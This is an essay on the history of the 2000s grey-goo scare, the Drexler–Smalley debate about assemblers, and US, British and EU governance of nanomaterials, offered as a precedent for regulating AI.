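# The grey-goo scare and nanotechnology governance in the 2000s as lessons for AI regulation

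## How grey goo became a public fear, 1986–2004

Nanotechnology is the design and use of structures, devices and materials whose shape and size are controlled at a scale of roughly 0.2 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres thick. Grey goo (gray goo in American spelling) is a scenario in which self-copying machines of this size multiply out of control and consume the living world. The American engineer Eric Drexler described it in 1986, but for fourteen years few people outside a small circle of enthusiasts took an interest. Between 2000 and 2004 it appeared in a much-discussed magazine essay, in a best-selling novel and on the front pages of British newspapers, while campaigners called for a moratorium (a temporary halt to research, production or sale). Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the episode as a precedent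 for handling a technology whose worst dangers are still hypothetical.

The word "nanotechnology" covered two very different things in those years. One was ordinary chemistry and materials science at a small scale. Laboratories and companies were making carbon nanotubes, thin coatings and manufactured nanoparticles, which are particles deliberately made at the nanoscale. Such a particle has a far larger share of its atoms at the surface than a larger grain of the same substance, so its reactivity and toxicity can differ. Sunscreens containing manufactured nanoparticles were already on sale. None of these materials could move about, build anything or copy itself.

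The other was Drexler's proposal for a "molecular technology" that would handle atoms one by one. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), a reissue of his 1986 book, contrasts this with "bulk technology", which handles atoms in crowds, whether the product is a flint chip or a silicon chip. Drexler also called molecular technology "nanotechnology", but chemists and funding agencies came to use that word for bulk technology.

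### The arithmetic of copying

The proposal centred on the assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds objects, possibly including copies of itself, by positioning atoms or molecules. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's description of a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long, conveyors that bring in molecules, and a tape whose bumps encode where the arm puts each piece. Drexler thought a million movements a second was a modest pace because the arm is some fifty million times shorter than a human one. He estimated that a self-copying system with several arms, a tape reader and a simple computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, then raised the figure to a billion to leave room for error. At a million atoms per second, the system would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under seventeen minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium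 takes to divide.

A machine that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself would make 36 copies in ten hours if it worked alone. If every copy also starts copying as soon as it is finished, the population doubles 36 times in those ten hours, reaching about 69 billion. That many machines would still be hard to see. If each contained a billion carbon atoms, it would weigh roughly 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, and all of them together would weigh little more than a milligram. Thirty more doublings would take about eight more hours and bring the total past a ton. At the same rate, the machines would outweigh the Earth less than two days after the first one started copying.

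Drexler imagined a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, which would run dry long before its copies could outweigh the solar system. Compute! (1987), a home-computer magazine, left out this limit and told its readers that replicators would feed on "air or mud" and outweigh the solar system after a couple of days.

The grey-goo passage in Drexler's book relies less on this calculation than on a comparison with living things. Drexler warns that artificial "bacteria" tough enough to eat anything might out-compete real ones, spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days, at least if nobody had prepared for them. Freitas and Merkle trace the worry back to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson.

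Nobody published a quantitative check until 2000, when Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, estimated how fast such machines could eat the biosphere, a process he named "ecophagy". Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, began with a case worse than Drexler's. The smallest plausible replicator might have 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. With no other limit, its descendants would convert the world's biomass in 7,600 seconds, just over two hours.

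The machines would face several limits. Rock is almost useless as fuel, since natural radioactivity in the crust yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre and the nanomachine designs of the time needed at least 100,000. Living matter would be the likely target because it supplies both energy and carbon, but carbon makes up only about 23 per cent of its weight. Other ingredients are scarce, and in the worst case among the published designs, a shortage of sulphur could make each copying cycle up to 41 times as long. Machines drifting on the wind from a single point would also need weeks to cover the globe, although anyone who released them from many points could remove that obstacle.

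Waste heat does most of the work in the analysis. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of diamond-like machinery releases about 100 megajoules. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of temperature, and it already has sunlight to get rid of. If the surface is to stay at or below a temperature T, the last doubling must therefore take at least

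t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

where E is the energy released in that doubling, R the Earth's radius, ε how readily the surface radiates, σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and S the absorbed sunlight. Freitas computed the result for several temperatures and for machines of different efficiency:

| Surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (about 4°C of warming) | about 19 months | about 14 hours |
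| 300 K | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

If the machines must keep the surface at 300 K, heat starts to slow their growth when they amount to only 0.001 per cent of the biomass. The remaining seventeen doublings then take about seven months.

The results here depend on the middle column. Drexler had suggested that dissipation could in theory fall to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a figure that would leave almost no reassurance. Freitas answered that no known design came close, and that machines able to digest every kind of tissue would probably be inefficient. Even on his preferred numbers, the heat would only provide warning time, and something else would have to destroy the goo. To counter a version that floats in the air and lives on sunlight and carbon dioxide, Freitas sketched a fleet of 4.4 × 10^22 non-copying robots that would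 sweep the atmosphere with a net. They would be launched in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites, though nobody knew how to build either the robots or the goo.

Freitas judged that a machine able to live on any organism was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because it would demand a long and deliberate design effort. This point undermines the popular story more than the paper's thermodynamic argument does. He still recommended an immediate international moratorium on hardware experiments with replicators that forage for themselves, along with infrared monitoring from satellites and research on defences.

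### Joy's case for giving the technology up

Freitas was responding to *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, which until then had promoted digital technology. Bill Joy was cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had helped create the Java programming language. In the essay, he recalled reading Drexler with pleasure in the 1980s and then hearing from physicists that nanotechnology might never work. In the summer of 1999 another physicist, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that circuits built from single-molecule components had become practical. Joy concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was likely within twenty years.

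Joy's argument starts from the danger that a thing that copies itself can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He found this property in genetic engineering and robotics as well as in nanotechnology. He feared an engineered plague. He also expected computing power to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and thought it a small step from there to a robot species that might displace humanity. Joy himself wrote that grey goo could stem from "a simple laboratory accident", but Freitas's paper mistakenly prints the line as part of a quotation from Drexler.

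John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid attacked the forecast in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. Drexler and his colleague Ralph Merkle had worked alongside them at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory. Brown and Duguid accepted that the pair's simulations showed such devices to be possible in theory, but objected that nobody had laid out a route from simulation to a working system. Joy's reasoning does have this gap, because a circuit made of molecules does not build anything, let alone itself. Twenty years later, nobody had built an assembler. Brown and Duguid did worse on robots. They thought computer science was about as far as ever from the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, but computers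 now hold fluent conversations.

Joy then argued that the new technologies would let individuals and small groups cause destruction once possible only for states. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity, whereas the new technologies would require only knowledge. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Freitas's estimate of the design effort counts against this argument when applied to grey goo, but much less when applied to engineered disease.

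Joy thought the new technologies were more dangerous because of who was developing them. Governments had built the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit and under competition, with no clear line between civilian and military work. Brown and Duguid replied that Joy had left society out. They argued that protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours had greatly slowed nuclear power, and that consumer boycotts had done much the same to genetically modified food in the previous year. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), they agreed that self-replication posed a serious challenge but complained that technological tunnel vision makes threats look large and solutions small. They also credited Joy with contributing to the social response they described,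 since warnings help prompt a society to act.

Drexler had proposed a defence against grey goo, a shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy thought the shield would be as dangerous as grey goo, because nothing could guarantee that it would never attack the biosphere itself. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation in a hotel bar had first alarmed Joy in 1998, was more optimistic about defence. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, pointed out that computer viruses also copy themselves, yet had not destroyed the networks they lived in because defences had evolved alongside them. He put the damage at well under a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computing. Computer viruses do not kill people, but Kurzweil replied that a lethal threat would call forth a far stronger response. He may be right, but antivirus software improved through many small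 failures, and people might not survive a first failure against a replicator that can eat the biosphere.

Joy ruled out both shields and flight into space. The one realistic course he saw was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He took arms control as the precedent. The United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally, and the conventions of 1972 and 1993 had then banned biological and chemical weapons more generally. To verify relinquishment, Joy wanted a regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale that would cover companies and computer networks. He also wanted new protection for trade secrets and an oath obliging scientists to blow the whistle.

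He admitted that verification gets harder as forbidden work comes to resemble permitted work, and that the problem had been simpler in 1945. The Biological Weapons Convention was a weaker model than the essay suggests. It has no inspection system, the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after signing it, and talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001.

Kurzweil accepted that the dangers were real but disputed how much research to give up. He argued that abandoning a whole field would drive it underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would not build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, a limit proposed in a draft guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute. They would also use Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a machine carries no instructions for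 copying itself and must receive them from a secure central source.

Max More, the philosopher behind the transhumanist Extropy Institute, doubted that even this would bind everyone. His *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) argued that six billion people would never agree to forgo such benefits, and that a partial renunciation would leave careful people without defences while reckless ones continued the work. He concluded that open societies should speed up their research. Freitas and Merkle later based the argument on two premises: attempts to block the research will fail, and they will slow the development of defences more than anything else. The second premise is the doubtful one, because it assumes that defences can be developed in time to stop the threats.

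More also objected on ethical grounds that relinquishment would leave billions of people to illness and death that the technologies might prevent. Evidence about assemblers could not settle this ethical disagreement with Joy, because More thought mere survival was an inadequate goal and relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's odds.

### From *Wired* to the front pages

Joy's standing brought the idea to an audience that Drexler had never reached. Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, noted in July that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had appeared on CNN. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits the essay with introducing activist watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had been discussing for decades.

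Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park*, published the novel *Prey* in November 2002. In it, a swarm of microscopic robots escapes from a laboratory in the Nevada desert, reproduces, learns and hunts people. Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* traced the plot to Drexler and reported that a film was on the way. Dyson wrote a sceptical review, which *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* cites as a corrective to Crichton's villains. He pointed out that air is so thick for machines of that size that the swarm could barely have caught a snail.

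Two months after the novel appeared, the ETC Group (the Action Group on Erosion, Technology and Concentration), which had made its name opposing genetically modified crops, published an 80-page report, *The Big Down* (2003). The report distinguished the nanoparticles already in cosmetics and coatings from molecular manufacturing, the proposed making of products with assemblers or other atomically precise machines. The group said that molecular manufacturing must not proceed, "even in the laboratory", without broad public understanding and assessment. It also called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. According to Semiconductor Digest, the group had made that call before, and industry sources thought the report's questions were important but its recommendations misguided.

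The argument about nanoparticles did not depend on assemblers. That April, ETC Group (2003) explained that sunscreens containing nanoparticles were on sale, some of them for infants, and that regulators did not test a nano-sized ingredient if they had already approved the same substance in larger form. Kevin Ausman, who helped run a federally funded nanotechnology centre at Rice University, told The New York Times that ETC was the first nonscientific group to take up the toxicity of nanomaterials. He was dismayed that it also warned of "green goo", its name for runaway organisms produced by merging nanotechnology with biology. ETC considered green goo the more serious of the two threats.

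Newspapers preferred to write about grey goo. On 24 January 2003, a few days before the release of *The Big Down*, the campaign site GMWatch's bulletin *Nanobiotech Comes Alive!/Greygoo Armageddon* (2003) carried a *Daily Mail* item under the heading "Greygoo Armageddon". That spring reporters learned that Prince Charles, a prominent critic of genetically modified food, had taken an interest in the subject, and newspapers ran headlines saying that he feared a grey-goo nightmare. According to ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince*, Charles had ordered several copies of *The Big Down*, in which four of the 80 pages dealt with molecular manufacturing.

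Prince Charles answered the headlines in the summer of 2004 with *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, published in the *Independent on Sunday*. He wrote that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that self-replicating robots would devour the planet. He asked instead whether risk assessment would keep pace with sales, who would own the patents, who would be liable for harm, and why the European Union was spending only an estimated 5 per cent of its nanotechnology research budget on environmental, social and ethical questions. A few weeks later, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report that also set grey goo aside.

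According to the same article, only 29 per cent of the British population recognised the word "nanotechnology", and those who did were generally positive about it. Grey goo had frightened headline writers, and it worried scientists and ministers who remembered the fight over genetically modified crops, but their reactions are poor evidence that the public was frightened.

### Whether assemblers could work at all

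Many scientists thought the discussion pointless because the machines were impossible. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* called grey goo a purely imaginary danger because no assemblers existed, nobody really knew how to build one, and any that did exist would soon run out of raw material, as bacteria do. The best-known sceptic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecule C60.

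In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley first explained why the proposal depended so heavily on self-copying machines. A single machine placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make a few grams of material. Making a useful amount would take an enormous number of machines, which would have to build one another.

Smalley then gave two reasons why no assembler could work. The first, which he called "fat fingers", was a lack of space. When a chemical bond forms, the atoms around the site shift too, so an assembler would have to control perhaps a dozen atoms at once, each with its own manipulator. Manipulators are themselves made of atoms, and that many would not fit in a space about a nanometre across. The second reason, "sticky fingers", was that an atom would bond to the tip that carried it and would not come off in the right place.

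Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003, and on 1 December *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it with Smalley's response and a further letter from each man. Drexler wrote that none of his designs used such fingers. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule on the end of an arm and bring it to a chosen site, where ordinary chemistry would form the bond. He cited the ribosome as proof that something of the kind works, since it builds proteins to a coded plan without fingers.

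Smalley used the comparison against Drexler. If assemblers worked like enzymes and ribosomes, they would presumably need water and could make only the materials that living things make, which do not include steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would use neither enzymes nor liquid. Arms and conveyors would carry the molecules and determine which of them met by controlling their positions. Smalley thought this brought back the original difficulty. He argued that pushing two molecules together does not produce the desired reaction, because the surrounding atoms must also follow the right path, and that only something like an enzyme can guide them.

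Neither man won the debate. Smalley's finger argument addressed a machine that Drexler had not proposed, and a 2003 experiment had already cast doubt on its absolute form. A group at Osaka University had used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place. But moving atoms of one element in one crystal is very far from building a machine that can copy itself, and Drexler could not point to any demonstrated set of reactions that would make such a machine possible. Smalley closed by blaming Drexler for scaring children. He had been reading essays by Texas schoolchildren, nearly half of whom thought self-copying nanobots were possible.

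In 2004 Drexler dropped the free-living replicator from his plan. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe exponential manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. Smalley's 19-million-year calculation still held, and productive capacity would still have to double repeatedly, but they argued that this didn't require free-living machines. A factory the size of a desktop appliance could hold its nanomachines in place, feed them purified chemicals, take instructions from an outside computer and make, among other products, the parts of a second factory.

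Small machines would build small blocks, and larger machines would join them together. Freitas and Merkle call this "convergent assembly". Drexler estimated that ten such stages would lead from molecules to a car if each piece consisted of a thousand smaller ones. Such machinery cannot move about, live off natural materials or mutate, so a fault would make it stop.

Phoenix and Drexler did not rule out grey goo. Someone might build a foraging replicator on purpose, though it would be very difficult and bring little gain, and they wanted to ban anything resembling one. They worried more about weapons made with the same factories, because such weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract funding, and they thought the subject belonged with military competition and arms control.

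## What governments did, from the US initiative to rules for nanomaterials

While Drexler and Smalley argued about assemblers, governments were paying for nanoscale chemistry and materials science. The largest programme was the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates the work of US federal agencies. Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, proposed it at the White House in March 1999 on behalf of eight agencies, as he recalls in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (2023). President Clinton announced it in January 2000, shortly before Joy's essay appeared. Its first annual budget was $464 million, and by 2005 about 80 countries had their own nanotechnology activities.

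### What Congress asked for

Congress gave the initiative a lasting legal basis in December 2003 with the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). Most of the Act concerns research centres, coordination between agencies and American competitiveness, and it gave regulators no new powers over products. But it required the programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns while the technology was still developing. Two of its examples, enhancing human intelligence and developing AI "which exceeds human capacity", are closer to Joy's worries than to the safety of products such as sunscreen.

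Every interdisciplinary research centre in the programme had to include work on these concerns. The programme's coordination office had to arrange regular public discussions, such as citizens' panels or consensus conferences, in which a small group of lay people questions experts and then writes recommendations. The Act required the council in charge of the programme to consider these recommendations, but not to follow them.

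The Act authorised nearly $3.7 billion for five agencies over the fiscal years 2005 to 2008. The Environmental Protection Agency's share was $24.8 million, or less than 0.7 per cent. Other agencies also studied safety, so this figure understates total federal spending on safety research. Official figures in *Settling into the midstream?* (Bosso, 2016) show that federal agencies spent $34.8 million on environmental, health and safety research in 2005 and $91.6 million in 2010, when it made up just over 5 per cent of a $1.7 billion programme. Officials cited these figures in reply to a series of critical articles on AOL News. They added that the risks found so far were "essentially theoretical" and had to be balanced against growth and jobs. One weakness of this argument is that a risk tends to stay theoretical when few people study it.

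In 2003 the House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of whether molecular manufacturing, as Drexler proposed it, was feasible. The final Act called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure without any machine to place them, as soap molecules do when they form a film. Chemists already used self-assembly, so the new wording avoided the disputed question. Yet the drafters had evidently heard of grey goo, because the Act also required an assessment of the need for guidelines on self-replicating nanoscale machines, on their release into nature and on defensive technologies. It assigned this work to the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science.

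The council published its review in 2006 as *A Matter of Size*. Its committee found self-assembly feasible for simple materials and devices but unlikely to be enough for complex ones. The committee also considered the kind of manufacturing Drexler proposed, although the Act no longer mentioned it by name. It accepted that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform, but thought nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates and energy efficiency they would eventually reach. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. This judgement was milder than Smalley's and left open whether assemblers were feasible.

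The initiative outlasted its original funding provisions. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* that the Act authorised money for the agencies only up to fiscal 2008, but many of its other provisions have no end date. Congress was still amending the Act in December 2022. By 2023 the agencies had spent about $40 billion in all, according to Roco, who led the initiative in its early years and remains enthusiastic about it. His figures also show that safety research has stopped growing, with American authors publishing about 1,185 papers on nanotoxicity in 2020 and 1,002 in 2022.

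### The British inquiry

The British government asked for advice before it wrote any law. In June 2003, a few months after the "grey goo" headlines, it commissioned a study from the Royal Society (the national academy of sciences) and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Ann Dowling, a mechanical engineer at Cambridge, chaired the working group. Its members included the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt, the consumer advocate Deirdre Hutton and the psychologist Nick Pidgeon, as well as chemists, physicists and doctors. The group published the written and oral evidence it took online, and held workshops with scientists, companies and campaigners. The academies published the report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (Royal Society, 2004), on 29 July 2004.

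The group also commissioned a survey of 1,005 people in Great Britain. It found that 29 per cent had heard of nanotechnology, which matches the figure Prince Charles quoted that summer. Only 19 per cent could define it in any way. Of these, 68 per cent expected it to improve life and 4 per cent expected it to make life worse. The last two percentages come from only about 190 people, who probably followed science more closely than most, so they are a poor guide to national opinion. But only about eight of those people expected nanotechnology to make life worse, and the number would surely have been higher if the public had feared grey goo.

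The group dealt with grey goo in Annex D, where it wrote that nobody had any idea how to make a self-replicating mechanical machine at any scale. It had seen no evidence that anyone would develop such machines in the foreseeable future, so it directed regulators to more pressing concerns. This advice held even if assemblers were possible in principle, though the annex is sometimes remembered as a refutation of Drexler. A regulator in 2004 had no such machine to inspect and no company to license, while products containing manufactured nanoparticles were already on sale.

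The working group found nanoparticles harder to assess than grey goo. Anthony Seaton, a specialist in occupational medicine who sat on the group, described its discussions in the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009). The physicists could deal with grey goo "from first principles", he recalled, but the doctors could not do the same for nanoparticles, because nobody understood well enough how small particles interact with cells. The doctors reasoned from known hazards instead, using asbestos as the model for carbon nanotubes, which are also long and thin, and air pollution as the model for rounder particles.

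Both comparisons had some evidence behind them. *Nanotechnology*, a chapter by Hansen, Maynard and colleagues that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, traces the early warnings to 1990, when researchers found that ultrafine titanium dioxide and aluminium oxide inflamed rats' lungs far more than coarser particles did. Surface area might explain the difference. A gram of 20-nanometre particles has 25 times as much surface as a gram of 500-nanometre particles of the same material, and therefore far more contact with tissue. But some later experiments found no link between surface area and harm, so regulators could not simply replace limits based on weight with limits based on surface area.

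The asbestos comparison gained support after the report appeared. In 2008 researchers injected carbon nanotubes into the body cavities of mice, and the long ones caused inflammation like that from long asbestos fibres, while the short ones did not. Injection bypasses the defences of the nose and throat, but when chemical companies made animals inhale nanotubes, they also found inflammation in the lungs.

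The working group concluded that many uses of nanotechnology posed no new risk. It was concerned about free particles, those not fixed inside a solid material. It wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals even when the same substance was already sold in larger form. It also wanted scientific committees to assess nanoparticle ingredients before they went into products, and ingredient lists to name them. It recommended that factories and laboratories handle nanoparticles as if they were hazardous and keep them out of waste streams as far as possible.

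To fill the gaps in knowledge, the group proposed a research centre on nanoparticle safety, which it expected to cost £5–6 million a year for ten years. It also asked for a properly funded public dialogue and for independent reviews, after two and five years, of what the government had done.

The group recommended one narrow ban rather than the general moratorium that the ETC Group had demanded. Some companies wanted to clean polluted soil and groundwater by injecting free nanoparticles, and the group asked the government to prohibit this until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The ETC Group's *UK Report* (2004) found "More Hits than Misses" in the recommendations, and the Trades Union Congress backed them and called for strong rules to protect workers.

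### Two years later, and five

The government replied in February 2005. It welcomed the report, agreed that consumers should be able to make informed choices and supported caution about releasing nanoparticles into the environment. But it declined to fund the centre. Instead, a committee of officials would coordinate research, and scientists would propose their own projects through the ordinary grants system. The academies had recommended a centre because they doubted that this system would produce the studies regulators needed.

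In October 2006 the academies reviewed progress on each of their recommendations in the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006), which has the same title as the original report.

| What the academies asked for in 2004 | Position in October 2006 |
|---|---|
| A safety research centre | None; a "lack of research" in the two years since |
| New-chemical status for nanoparticles | Only for new substances such as fullerenes, not for nanoscale titanium dioxide |
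| A ban on free nanoparticles in environmental clean-up | No ban; the government relied on industry's restraint |
| Safety assessment of ingredients before use | Data on fine zinc oxide in sunscreens apparently still missing after three years |
| Nanoparticles named in ingredient lists | No known progress |
| Reviews of existing regulation | Published by three government bodies |
| Public dialogue | Some progress, but weak links to policy |
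| An independent review after two years | Under way |

The government had carried out the cheap recommendations and neglected the expensive one, on which several others depended. Its regulators reviewed their rules, as the academies had asked, and concluded that they needed more research to tell whether the rules were adequate. They could not prohibit the release of free nanoparticles without evidence of harm, and the government was not paying for the studies that might supply it. In March 2007 the Council for Science and Technology, a government advisory body, put the government's spending on the safety of nanomaterials at an average of about £600,000 a year, roughly a tenth of the cost of the proposed centre.

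The public dialogue ran into a similar problem, with the academies complaining that no mechanism existed for bringing its results into policy. A "people's inquiry" held with the Environment Agency made twelve recommendations. One was that nobody should use nanoparticles to clean up the environment until their long-term effects were known, which was close to what the academies had said. Another group of citizens, NanoJury, asked for labels on consumer products.

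By 2009 the centre still did not exist. Andrew Maynard, who had helped lead the US government's work on nanotechnology risks, wrote in the Responsible Nano Forum's collection that the academies' 2004 recommendations were still just as relevant. He pointed to 45 sites around the world where companies or agencies were releasing free nanoparticles into soil and groundwater, against the report's advice.

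Seaton was more satisfied. He thought the report had prevented a fight like the one over genetically modified crops by reducing the anxieties of the public and the researchers. A substantial research effort had begun even though the government had set aside almost no new money. He had also been less keen than his colleagues on the centre. He observed that a committee on any subject will ask for more research on it, and that a medical funder comparing nanoparticles with pandemics, vaccines or brain disease would have ranked nanoparticles low.

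Seaton's point about priorities is fair, and it makes the refusal to fund a centre look less negligent. His claim that the report averted a fight is harder to assess, because he helped write it and nobody can know what would have happened without it. The survey suggests that most people had no strong feelings for the report to calm.

Maynard and Seaton agreed that there was no known case of nanomaterials injuring anyone. This was weak reassurance about nanotubes, because if they act like asbestos, the cancers would typically take decades to appear. The following month, a Chinese medical team described seven women with serious lung damage, two of whom died. The women had worked in a badly ventilated workshop, spraying a coating that contained nanoparticles. The team suspected the nanoparticles, but other toxicologists thought fumes from the coating could explain the illness.

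### From voluntary reports to binding rules

Regulators first asked companies what they were making. Britain's environment department opened a voluntary reporting scheme in September 2006, and the academies urged it to make reporting compulsory if few companies took part. The scheme received thirteen submissions in two years and stayed voluntary until it closed. The US Environmental Protection Agency started its own scheme in January 2008. By the end of that year, 29 companies had reported on 123 materials, and the agency estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the market had not been reported.

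France made reporting compulsory in 2013 for anyone who produced, imported or distributed at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year, and received more than 3,000 declarations in the first round. That was far more than the voluntary schemes had received, but the total overstates how much new technology those schemes had missed, because many of the declarations covered silica, carbon black and other powders that industry had used for decades.

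Cosmetics were the first products subject to binding rules on labelling nanomaterials. A European Union regulation adopted in 2009 and applied from July 2013 requires manufacturers to print "(nano)" after each nanomaterial in the ingredient list. They must also notify the European Commission of most products containing nanomaterials six months before sale, so that its scientific committee can examine any that cause concern. The rules cover only nanomaterials that are insoluble or persist in the body. For these materials, labelling became mandatory nine years after the academies had recommended it. The Commission can also ban ingredients, and in 2024 it prohibited nanoscale copper, gold and platinum in cosmetics, among other materials, after its scientists found grounds for concern and too little data to dispel them.

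For most other products, regulators in 2013 still had little idea what was on sale. Hansen and colleagues used an American research project's inventory, which listed 212 consumer products in 2006 and 1,317 in 2011. It relied on companies' own claims and gave no quantities. They concluded that political decision-makers had yet to address many of the shortcomings in legislation, research and risk assessment, and that chemists still had no clear rules for designing safety into new materials. Maynard co-wrote the chapter, so it is not wholly independent of his 2009 complaint, but the missing data on production and sales support that complaint.

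The largest gap was in REACH, the EU law under which companies register the chemicals they make or import. The EU adopted it in 2006 without any special provision for nanomaterials, and the Royal Society identified two faults. A company could register a nanoparticle using safety tests on larger grains of the same chemical. The law also required registration only for chemicals made or imported in amounts of at least one tonne a year, which most nanomaterials would not reach, even though they might do more harm per gram.

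The EU corrected the first fault with rules that applied from January 2020, but it kept the one-tonne threshold. Companies must now describe each nanoform (a version of a substance with a particular size, shape and surface treatment) and show that their safety data apply to it. They may group similar nanoforms. This is close to what the academies had wanted more than fifteen years earlier, in 2004.

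US regulators applied the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 to nanomaterials. The Environmental Protection Agency decided in 2008 that a nanoscale version of a listed chemical was not a new chemical if its molecules were the same. Carbon nanotubes counted as new and needed review before manufacture, whereas nanoscale titanium dioxide did not. Since 2017 the agency has required companies to report once on the nanoscale materials they make, including production volumes, exposure and any hazard data they hold, but it does not require them to run new tests.

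Bosso attributes this outcome to the age of the regulatory system. Statutes, court decisions and bureaucratic routines were already in place when nanomaterials arrived, and the organised interests involved could not agree on changes. He predicted that fundamental reform was unlikely without a perceived crisis. Within weeks of the paper's publication in 2016, Congress passed the first major overhaul of the 1976 Act, with support from both parties and no nanotechnology scare to prompt it. The overhaul counts against his prediction, but the new law contained nothing specific to nanomaterials, which fits his explanation.

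RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, reviewed the results in *25 years of progress in nanoscience and technology* (2025). It drew on a history of nanosafety by experts from the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that coordinates chemical testing. The main obstacles had been technical: agreeing on what counts as a nanomaterial, developing reliable tests and making the results comparable. The OECD now has test guidelines specific to nanomaterials, but researchers still lack data on what workers and the environment are actually exposed to. RIVM asked whether safety rules could keep up with new materials, and judged European work on the problem too fragmented. It was least sure about which rules cover "bionanomaterials", which combine synthetic and biological components.

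## What researchers concluded about hype, fear and early governance

RIVM's worry that safety rules cannot keep up with new materials is an old one. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers quote the dilemma but neglect his advice for living with it. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, favour reversible choices, and prefer many small units to a few very large ones.

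Nanomaterials show how hard it is to learn about a technology's effects early. Rejeski, in *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier* (2011), cites an estimate that testing just 190 nanomaterials already in production would cost between $249 million and almost $1.2 billion. The more thorough programme would take 34 to 53 years.

Carbon nanotubes fit the dilemma less well, because the warning came early. In 1992 Gerald Coles, an industrial hygienist, wrote to *Nature* that ultra-thin fibres might harm the workers who handled them. In 1998 a journalist at *Science* asked whether nanotubes were the next asbestos. The US Environmental Protection Agency did not begin enforcing pre-manufacture reviews until 2009. Coles needed only the fibres' resemblance to a known hazard to raise his concern, but for more than fifteen years governments spent little on finding out whether he was right.

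### Steering without prediction

In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) argued that nobody had to choose between the competing forecasts for nanotechnology. Joy had predicted disaster, while the US government was justifying more than $400 million a year in spending with promises of sweeping benefits. Guston and Sarewitz thought both forecasts were too extreme. Forecasters cannot predict individual hurricanes far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans still limit the damage. Central bankers change interest rates slightly and watch what happens. Guston and Sarewitz argued that a society could likewise steer a technology in small steps if it monitored the results closely and corrected its mistakes.

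This reasoning assumes that people survive their mistakes, so it suits the risks of nanoparticle sunscreen better than those of grey goo. Guston and Sarewitz conceded that small steps make manageable consequences more likely but do not guarantee them.

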